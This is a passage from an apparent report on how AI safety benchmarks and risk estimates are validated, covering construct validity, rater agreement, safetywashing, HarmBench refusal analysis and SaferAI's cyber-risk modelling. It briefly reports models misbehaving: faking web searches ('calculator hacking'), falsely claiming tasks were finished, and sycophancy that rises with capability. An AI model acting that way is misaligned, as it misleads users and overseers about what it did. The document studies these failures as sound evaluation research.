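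AI developers rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate even the simple 3/n limit, let alone correct it for repeated questions. In a preliminary review of nine public safety documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact number of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials. None of the nine included the information on dependence between trials that a reader would need to interpret the result.

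## Testing whether a metric measures what it claims to measure

If AI developers published every number that Kaur looked for, readers would know how precise a score is, but not whether a model that refuses 95% of a benchmark's harmful requests is safer than one that refuses 90%. That depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the concept it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed ways to test construct validity because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and AI researchers have started to use these methods.

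A metric can be valid for one purpose and not for another. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, treats validity as a property of "a particular interpretation and use of a score". The second bank's count of requests for a human is probably a good guide to how many staff the bank needs but a poor guide to harm.

### The steps and what counts as failure

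Piorkowski and colleagues listed validity and reliability among the properties a metric should have. The table gives steps for testing whether a metric has them. Most of the steps correspond to kinds of validity that *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) takes from psychological testing.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the concept | Writes down what counts as an instance and what doesn't | Two people who read the definition would sort the same answers differently |
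| 2. Check coverage | Lists the parts of the concept and matches test items to each | An important part has no items, or the items mostly require some other skill |
| 3. Test reliability | Repeats the test on an unchanged system, and has a second person score the answers | Results vary about as much between repeats as between systems |
| 4. Test agreement | Compares the results with other measures of the same concept | The measures rank systems differently, and the definitions don't explain why |
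| 5. Test separation | Compares the results with measures of different concepts | The metric tracks another concept at least as closely as its own |
| 6. Test prediction | Compares the results with what happens when people use the system | Systems with better scores behave no better in use |

The order matters because a failure at one step makes later results hard to interpret. Suppose two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in their scores reflects real differences between models and the rest is noise. Under the standard model of measurement error, their expected correlation is at most √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.6, even if they measure exactly the same thing. An evaluator who skipped step 3 might see this low correlation at step 4 and wrongly conclude that the benchmarks measure different things.

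These steps have no agreed pass marks, so evaluators should choose theirs before they see the results. For comparison, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, and an average correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks of AI capability.

A bank with one chatbot can do steps 1, 2, 3 and 6. Steps 4 and 5 usually require results from dozens of systems, so they are better suited to whoever writes a profile or designs a benchmark.

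### Definitions and coverage

In the review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks for language models from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Most of the benchmarks (78.2%) defined the concept they were meant to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, which leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. "Harmlessness" is one of the contested concepts.

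A definition can pass the first step even if people disagree with it. If the bank defines harmful advice as advice that would cost a customer at least $10, two reviewers could apply that definition in the same way, and a reader who prefers $100 would know what to object to.

Coverage problems often start with the source of the questions. Bean and colleagues found that 27% of benchmarks used convenience sampling, taking items from whatever dataset was easily available. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would therefore not predict how it handles large numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

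Coverage is no better among benchmarks designed specifically for safety. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found the following:

- 38% (79) explicitly grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard.
- 81% (170) tested only risks that people already knew about, mostly with prompts fixed in advance.
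- 68% (143) relied on a single exchange between the user and the model.
- 17% (36) distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative. The 38% figure also doesn't measure quality, since a benchmark that cites a regulation can still ask poor questions and one that doesn't might be excellent. But without an outside reference point, it is hard to say what a change in score means. Yu and colleagues point out that if a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, its users' exposure to harm does not necessarily halve.

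The bank's record has good coverage because it uses a random sample of real answers from November. Such a sample includes answers to Spanish speakers, angry customers and people who ask the same thing three times, roughly in proportion to how often they contact the bank. It can still miss rare and serious cases.

### Reliability

Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the other 84%, readers cannot tell directly whether the scores of two models differ by more than the scores from two runs of the same model.

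Safety benchmarks have a further problem, because somebody has to judge each answer. Simple percentages can make judges look more consistent than they are. Suppose two reviewers each mark 20 of the bank's 2,000 answers as harmful, but only 10 answers appear on both lists. They disagree about 20 answers in total, so they agree on 99%. However, they would agree on about 98% if each had picked 20 answers at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

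κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.99 − 0.9802)/(1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The reviewers' kappa was 0.49, which much better reflects that they shared only half of their findings.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, who described how hard it is to get people to agree when they rate safety concepts. Five interviews can't show how common the problem is, but the reviewers also had some trouble agreeing. When Bean and colleagues had two experts review the same 46 papers, the experts' agreement averaged 0.524 on a similar kappa.

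Using an AI model as the judge makes scoring cheaper but doesn't establish that the scores are correct. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health and compared an AI judge with an expert on 30 answers. The two gave exactly the same rating 77% of the time. They disagreed mainly when the expert inferred a meaning from the conversation that nobody had stated outright, and distressed teenagers often express what they really mean indirectly.

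A benchmark can also fail this step because it is too easy. If nearly every model passes nearly every item, the benchmark is saturated, and the differences between models are too small to distinguish from noise. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites an analysis in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. Saturation depends on which models are being compared, so a benchmark that no longer separates the best models might still work for a bank choosing among small, cheap ones.

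### Agreement among measures of the same concept

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of agreement, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Of these, 17 were for capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were for safety concepts such as bias and refusal.

Benchmark designers often describe their concepts loosely, so Desai and colleagues first had to group benchmarks whose designers claim to measure much the same thing. For example, they put a benchmark described as measuring "safety discrimination capabilities" and another described as a "content safety dataset" under "safety detection". They then removed four saturated benchmarks and four whose rankings seemed to depend on whether models followed the required output format, which left 48 for the analysis.

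Their first method was rank correlation. If two benchmarks measure the same concept, they should put the models in a similar order. Spearman's coefficient is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

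Capability benchmarks with the same label correlated consistently with one another, but safety benchmarks did not. For refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations between pairs of benchmarks varied widely and were often near zero or negative. A negative correlation between two bias benchmarks means that models that look less biased on one tend to look more biased on the other.

Their second method, item response theory, analyzes individual answers instead of total scores. Psychologists use it to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Desai and colleagues used the simplest version, in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, as in the simple form of NIST's statistical model. An AI model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is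 one unit higher has a 73% chance.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid 20% of the answers and predicted them in two ways. One gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure the same thing, using separate abilities should barely improve the predictions. They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one.

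For pairs of benchmarks with the same label, separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of 0.012 for capability benchmarks and 0.032 for safety benchmarks. The larger gain for safety fits the rank correlations, but both gains are small on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, so the rank correlations seem to be the stronger evidence.

Desai and colleagues caution against concluding that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because two bias benchmarks might each be valid but define bias differently. They compare this with the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health. The signs don't have to correlate with each other for the total to be useful. An item response theory model with a single ability also assumes that each benchmark measures one thing, which is probably false for some of them.

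This caution protects the benchmarks' designers more than it helps people who use the results. If NIST asked developers to "report a bias metric", a developer could choose whichever valid benchmark its model did best on. To prevent this, NIST would have to name the benchmark, or at least the kind of bias to measure.

Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that its eight safety benchmarks are not interchangeable measures of a single property. It recommends that evaluators report distinct abilities separately and justify the weights in any combined score. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compares five benchmarks and finds that construct validity holds for concrete categories of harm but "fails substantially for normative and contextual ones". This suggests that a metric like the bank's, which counts answers that would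 cost a customer money, is more likely to be valid than a general score for "appropriate" behaviour.

High agreement can also mislead. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll had models from four companies respond to ordinary public conversations and used an AI judge to label responses as misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for creating artificial conversations designed to elicit serious misbehaviour, such as deception. The correlation was 0.973 for the 11 models in both rankings.

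This is far higher than the correlation between the SAT and ACT. However, in 3% of the public conversations the user had only said hello. Everyday behaviour may be a very good sign of how a model acts when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll suggest a more cautious explanation, that both methods mostly pick up a model's general quality. Evaluators can't tell which explanation is right from agreement alone, so they also need to test separation.

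### Separation from other concepts

Ren and colleagues made the best-known early case that some safety benchmarks really measure general capability. They took the scores of 26 chat models on a set of capability benchmarks and found the weighted combination that varied most between models. This combination, which they used as a capability score, captured about 71% of the variation in the benchmark scores. They then adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between each safety benchmark and the capability score.

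| Benchmark | Intended concept | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Understanding of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 0.79 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information to answer | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −0.50 |
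| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The negative figures are arguably more worrying, since they mean the more capable models were more sycophantic.

The choice of formula matters as well as the choice of questions. A common way to score calibration is the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. Consider two models:

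- The first is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.
- The second is right 90% of the time but always says it is 99% sure. Its Brier score is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99² ≈ 0.10.

The first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident, but the second gets the better score because it is more accurate. In Ren and colleagues' data for language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while a formula that measures only calibration error had a correlation of 0.20.

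Ren and colleagues add that a low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that gave every model a random score would also have a correlation near zero.

Later work has partly confirmed their result. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. The relationship was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Their main findings held when they analysed models released before and after October 2024 separately, so the pattern is not limited to older models. But they did not control for general ability, which could affect scores on many benchmarks at once. Reasoning benchmarks also correlated about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, which made the two kinds of capability benchmark hard to tell apart.

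Refusal benchmarks separated much better. Some test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first kind and fails the second. Desai and colleagues found a strong inverse correlation between the two, as the benchmarks' designers intended. A profile that named only the first kind would reward a chatbot for refusing everything, so a profile should probably name both.

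#### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

Desai and colleagues looked more closely at BBQ, which asks questions such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong?" The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it associates strength with men or because it reasons badly about what the passage implies.

They found that BBQ's accuracy score correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The difference in the average size of the correlations was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. This is a clear failure at step 5, and it matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a commercial model. They report BBQ's separate bias score less often.

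A second benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, tracked knowledge more closely than bias. In this benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 from details such as race, gender, age and education, and it scores worse if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about real inequality may make predictions that differ more by group, and so score worse. The same kind of comparison can also support a benchmark's label. OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal, correlated far more closely with other over-refusal benchmarks than with any of the three capability concepts tested.

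#### The effect of answer format

Benchmarks may also rank models similarly because they share a format. Desai and colleagues compared three formats: multiple choice, free responses that must match a set answer exactly, and free responses that an AI model judges. In a regression that included both format and concept, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they reduced the formats to two categories, AI-judged and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

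The study found a similar pattern among bias benchmarks. One benchmark's race and gender questions produced more similar rankings than two different benchmarks' gender questions did. So if a developer reports that its model did well on three bias tests, a reader should check whether they are three versions of the same test.

The scoring formula can even reward a model that pays no attention to the questions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which models read records of AI agents' actions and label them safe or unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

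F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. By the formula, that score implies that about 53% of the records are unsafe. An agent that used this program as its safety monitor would never complete a task. Evaluators can catch this kind of failure with little effort by scoring a few programs that always give the same answer before they test any model.

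### Whether one score covers one behaviour

A single benchmark's score can also mix several concepts. HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard, combines five benchmarks into one safety score, and four of them seem to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether a single tendency to refuse explains those results. They could test only HarmBench, which had a pass rate of 67%, because the other three were saturated, with models passing 92% to 94% of the items on average.

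The data are the results of 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Of the items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 embed a harmful request in a longer context, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

They first tested whether a single ability score per model is enough to predict which items the model passes. They fitted item response models to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits. They measured error by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the item response model gave to the actual result.

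| Item response model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Best version with one ability | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each topic of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Using three abilities worked better than using one in all five splits, and using seven was hardly better than using three. Copyright stood out most. The abilities for direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only 0.45 and 0.60 with the ability for copyright. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, not on whether it recognises a request as harmful.

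When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one in every split, but the gap was much smaller (0.278 against 0.293). They do not claim this establishes two distinct concepts. The evidence is strong for separating copyright from the other items but weaker for splitting those other items.

The second test was for differential item functioning, which occurs when two groups with the same overall ability perform differently on a particular item. For example, a maths question about cricket might be harder for American pupils than for equally able Indian pupils. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them on overall refusal ability. If HarmBench measured only refusal, matched models should perform the same on each item regardless of developer.

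The company behind a model made a difference on 13 items when models were matched on a single score, but on only one item when they were matched separately for each type of request. This fits the idea that the single score had mixed different abilities together. However, each of the narrower abilities was estimated from the same items being tested, which could have hidden genuine differences between the companies. With only 11 models in the smaller group, the second test is weaker evidence than the first.

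In a made-up example, model A passes 180 of the direct requests, 80 of the contextual ones and 10 of the copyright ones, while model B passes 120, 55 and 95. Both pass 270 of the 398 items, or 68%. A school worried about dangerous instructions should prefer A, and a publisher worried about being sued should prefer B, but neither buyer could tell this from the overall score.

Stewart and colleagues used HELM's scoring of HarmBench, in which two AI models judge each response, and counted an item as a pass only if both judges gave it full marks. HarmBench's original scoring might give a different pattern. Even so, a framework could avoid most of the problem by calling for HarmBench results by type of request, which anyone with the item-level data can calculate in minutes.

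### Prediction of behaviour after release

Prediction is the step that matters most for risk, because a benchmark could pass the first five steps and still predict little about what happens to users. It also has the least evidence. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* says that safety evaluation "has barely scratched the surface" of the validation it would need to support claims with serious consequences.

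The limited evidence available gives little support to ordinary benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. A high score therefore doesn't rule out harm, but the study doesn't show whether models with higher scores caused less of it.

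OpenAI published the most direct comparison in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. An AI grader then counted how often the new model misbehaved. After release, the team ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compared the two rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

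They also checked OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these tests correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation did so 92% of the time. These percentages are based on a small number of cases, though. For GPT-5.4, only four of the nine types of misbehaviour that both methods covered changed by that much.

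The simulation also predicted the frequencies themselves fairly well. Across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast would do well on this measure. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that, for GPT-5.4, their method would predict rates better than assuming they stay the same from one model to the next. It did better for 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour but no better on average, so the results did not support the hypothesis. Where rates really did change, it did better in 8 of 11 cases.

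The simulation's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If OpenAI had set a threshold of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and failed afterwards. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they expect can be fixed.

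Even the good results warrant caution. The same kind of AI grader judged the responses before and after release, so if it overlooks some form of deception, it will do so both times and the prediction will still look accurate. The outcome measured was also misbehaviour in a response, not harm to a person. A model that lies about having searched the web might do one user no harm and another serious harm. Very rare failures are also as hard to rule out here as in any other test of limited size.

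Outsiders can't repeat the study because the conversations are private. Li and colleagues argue that researchers should integrate safety benchmarks with the settings where people use AI, which would require companies to share more with academic researchers. A partial substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll used about 100,000 of them to predict how often five OpenAI models misbehaved in real use. For 95% of the predictions, the error was at most a factor of about 11. The predictions were much worse for misbehaviour linked to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools.

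An estimate with an error that large would be useless for checking a threshold of 1%, but it can still separate common failures from very rare ones. It can also help to rank models. For a given type of misbehaviour, the ranking of the five models based on WildChat had an average correlation of 0.57 with the ranking based on real use.

A bank could copy OpenAI's method on a small scale. Before updating its chatbot, it could have the new version answer 2,000 of last month's real questions, record the predicted rate of harmful advice, and check the prediction a month later. It could also go further than OpenAI, because bad advice about fees causes losses that can be measured. If the measured rate of harmful advice falls from one version to the next but customers lose just as much money, the metric has failed. Counting only refunds would miss customers who never notice a wrong fee, so the bank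 would have to check a random sample of accounts.

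## Turning test results into probabilities of harm, and checking the estimates

A bank can find out what its chatbot's wrong answers cost by checking its customers' accounts. Someone testing whether an AI model could help criminals has no comparable records, and often has only a benchmark score. To estimate risk from that score, they have to estimate how often people will try to cause harm with the model, how often those attempts will succeed, and how much damage each success will do.

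### What a score leaves out

The bank's chatbot gives about 30 harmful answers among its 5,000 a day, a rate of 0.6%. If half of the customers who receive one follow it and lose an average of $40 each, the harm comes to $600 a day, or about $219,000 a year. A small bank whose chatbot has the same rate but gives only 50 answers a day would cause about $2,190 of harm a year. If the small bank's customers asked about mortgages and lost $4,000 each time instead, the harm would again be about $219,000 a year. The score is the same in all three cases because it doesn't account for frequency, exposure or size of loss.

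Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. Yet AI developers typically tie their safety limits to capabilities, adding safeguards when a model does well enough on a dangerous task. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that a company that never measured the risk can't tell how much those safeguards reduce it or whether they are sufficient.

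### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, published a method for filling this gap in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses cybercrime as its test case and has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allow 560 combinations, so the researchers keep a small, representative set.
2. Split each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
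3. Estimate the factors for a world without AI, from incident reports and historical rates.
4. Choose indicators, such as benchmark scores, that give evidence of how AI might change each factor.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of annual harm.

The basic arithmetic is multiplication. Here is an invented example:

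| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 6 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Successful attacks per year | 10 | 24 |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $48 million |

AI raises the number of attempts by half and the success rate by three percentage points, which more than doubles the expected damage. A benchmark score could be relevant to either change, but it can't replace the number of groups or the damage per success.

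SaferAI further splits the chance of success into a chance for each stage an attacker has to complete. Three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 40% give an overall chance of 8%. If AI raises one of the 40% stages to 80%, the overall chance doubles. Splitting the problem shows where AI helps most, and narrow questions are often easier to answer. But each expert may imagine a different way of completing each stage, so the product of their answers may not describe any attack that someone would carry out.

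For step 5, SaferAI uses expert elicitation, a structured way of turning specialists' judgement into numbers. The experts make estimates alone, discuss their reasons as a group, and then revise their estimates alone. The researchers combine the revised figures. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the experts don't have to agree.

In a three-point estimate, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between those two. Suppose the experts' best guess for the success rate with AI is 8%, with a range from 2% to 20%. If the other factors are unchanged, the expected damage could be from $12 million to $120 million. The bottom of that range is below the $20 million expected without AI, so the experts have not ruled out that AI makes the attackers less effective.

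The range also affects the average. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI fits a distribution whose mean is

mean = (a + 4m + b)/6

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. If the most likely damage is $2 million, but it could be as low as $1 million or as high as $15 million, the mean is (1 + 8 + 15)/6 = $4 million. The expected damage with AI is then $96 million a year, not $48 million. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would miss half of it.

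### Combining the uncertainties

When every factor is uncertain, SaferAI combines them with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values and records the result, then repeats this many times. If 30% of the results are above $100 million, the estimated probability that expected annual damage exceeds $100 million is 30%.

The simulation is necessary because multiplying all the lowest values together, and all the highest, gives a range that is far too wide. Suppose each of the four factors could be up to three times higher or lower than its best guess, with 90% confidence. If all four were three times too low, the total would be wrong by a factor of 3⁴ = 81. But if the errors are independent, some will usually cancel out. If they also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range of the total extends by a factor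 of 3^√4 = 9 in each direction. A central estimate of $48 million would then have a range of about $5 million to $430 million.

If the errors all move together, the factor of 81 is correct and the range runs from $0.6 million to $3.9 billion. This could easily happen with AI, because a model that is unexpectedly good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the others too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report from a workshop of 22 experts that most current risk models assume independence, rarely with good justification. Avoiding that assumption is laborious because somebody would have to estimate the correlation between every pair of factors, which means 10 estimates for five factors and 45 for ten.

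SaferAI deals with part of this problem by drawing all the factors in each run from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates are combined only with each other. It doesn't model the link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although a crime that succeeds more often will presumably attract more criminals.

The three-point estimates also describe uncertainty about averages, not how much harm varies from one attack or year to the next. If most years are mild and one in fifty is disastrous, the method will probably underestimate the risk, which is a serious limitation for anyone who mainly worries about catastrophes. SaferAI recommends modelling such extreme outcomes separately.

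### How two groups of experts read the same scores

Step 5 is the weakest step, because experts have to judge what a benchmark score implies about the real world. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tested it in a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025). They considered the stage of an attack on a large company in which a criminal group develops and deploys malicious software. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

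The researchers showed cybersecurity experts five tasks from Cybench, the hacking benchmark that xAI also names in its safety framework. The fastest human teams had solved the easiest task in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with help from an AI model, assuming that task was the hardest the model could reliably solve. They worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per task.

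Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood the question, which left five estimates for the hardest task. The study's overall estimates were a 30–35% chance of success with the AI models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

The second range doesn't show that the two groups disagreed. For the hardest task, the three remaining experts in one group gave final estimates of 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two remaining experts in the other group both gave 38%. The average of the five estimates is about 58%, which none of the experts gave.

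The groups interpreted the same information differently. Experts in the group with higher estimates reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. The others thought that benchmark tasks are too tidy and isolated to resemble real attacks, which are messy. If the invented $20 million example depended on this stage, and nothing else changed, the annual damage would rise to about $30 million under the lower estimate and about $57 million under the higher one. Murray and colleagues conclude that more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't resolve the disagreement. Researchers would have to study whether success on such tasks carries over to real attacks.

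Discussion also seems to have brought the estimates within each group closer together. On the fourth task, the more worried group's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% before the discussion and from 55% to 60% afterwards. The experts may have learned from one another, or one persuasive person may have swayed the rest. Two groups are too few to tell which, so agreement within a group is weak evidence that its members are right. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty had nudged them to raise their estimate each time.

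### Nine models and some simulated experts

SaferAI's larger cyber study, published with the six-step method, covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of them, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI capability, give a range and a reason for each of the 50 estimates, and then go through a second round. A firm of ten people could not do this for its chatbot, and even a large AI developer would struggle to repeat it for every new model.

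To scale up the estimation, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented cybersecurity experts. They compared its answers with the human ones for the ransomware scenario. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower.

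Errors of that size compound. If an estimator puts the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each 70% too low, its total is 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the correct one. In the study, the humans' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk were in some cases more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. So an organisation could truthfully report that its AI estimator matches human experts on probabilities and still be wrong about the risk by a factor of ten. The comparison doesn't show whose estimates were closer to the truth, and the humans also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities.

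In seven of the nine scenarios, the model's expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This is partly because the simulated experts' estimates allowed for the possibility that AI tools of that time might mislead attackers or slow them down. It is also partly an artefact of the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the earlier example, damage with a most likely value of $2 million and limits of $1 million and $15 million had a mean of $4 million. If an estimator keeps the most likely value but narrows the limits to $1 million and $3 million, the mean falls to $2 million, and the model shows AI halving the damage even though nobody believes it does.

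Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They published the numbers partly so that other experts could see which estimates they disagree with. That is a reasonable purpose. The artefact, for example, is an error that readers could find only because the numbers were published.

### Checking the estimates

Human and simulated experts may agree and still be wrong, so validating a risk estimate requires comparing at least part of it with evidence other than opinion.

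| Check | What the evaluator compares | Feasible for a rare catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | Experts' ranges with facts the researchers already have | Yes, but only on ordinary topics |
| Calibration of past forecasts | Stated probabilities with how often events happened | Only for smaller events that might precede it |
| Incident data | Predicted harm with recorded harm | No, apart from a loose upper limit |
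| Controlled trials | Predicted effect of AI on one stage with the measured effect | Yes, for stages that people can test safely |
| Sensitivity analysis | The model's results under different inputs | Yes, but it doesn't test the model against reality |

#### Scoring the experts

Researchers can include questions whose answers they know but the experts don't, such as how many attacks of a certain type an agency recorded last year. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such questions, about nine should contain the right answer. A well-calibrated expert would have six or fewer correct ranges only about 1% of the time, so even ten questions can reveal serious overconfidence. The researchers can then give an overconfident expert's other estimates less weight or widen the ranges.

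SaferAI gave its experts simple calibration exercises, but for the nine people in the cyber study it reports a different check. It tested whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they perhaps should if they respect their colleagues. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, so some evidently didn't treat disagreement as a reason for doubt. The researchers acknowledge that an expert could do perfectly on this measure even if the whole group was far from the truth.

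SaferAI also tested one of its reviewers, a cybersecurity expert, by asking for a review of twelve baseline probabilities. It had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them, and the expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert was reading carefully, but three items are too few to estimate how many errors reviewers usually miss. The bank did much the same when it mixed known harmful answers into its reviewers' sample.

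A larger panel would reduce the influence of any one person, but it wouldn't remove an error that all its members share. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe the harm from various AI risks would be over five years. The study covered ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to the erosion of democratic norms, and comparing them requires a judgement about how many deaths are as bad as the systematic suppression of voters. SaferAI avoided this by measuring all harm in dollars, which leaves out most of what makes some attacks terrible.

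Good results on questions with known answers also may not carry over to unprecedented harms. Someone who knows last year's crime figures well might have no special insight into an attack that has never happened.

#### Comparing predictions with events

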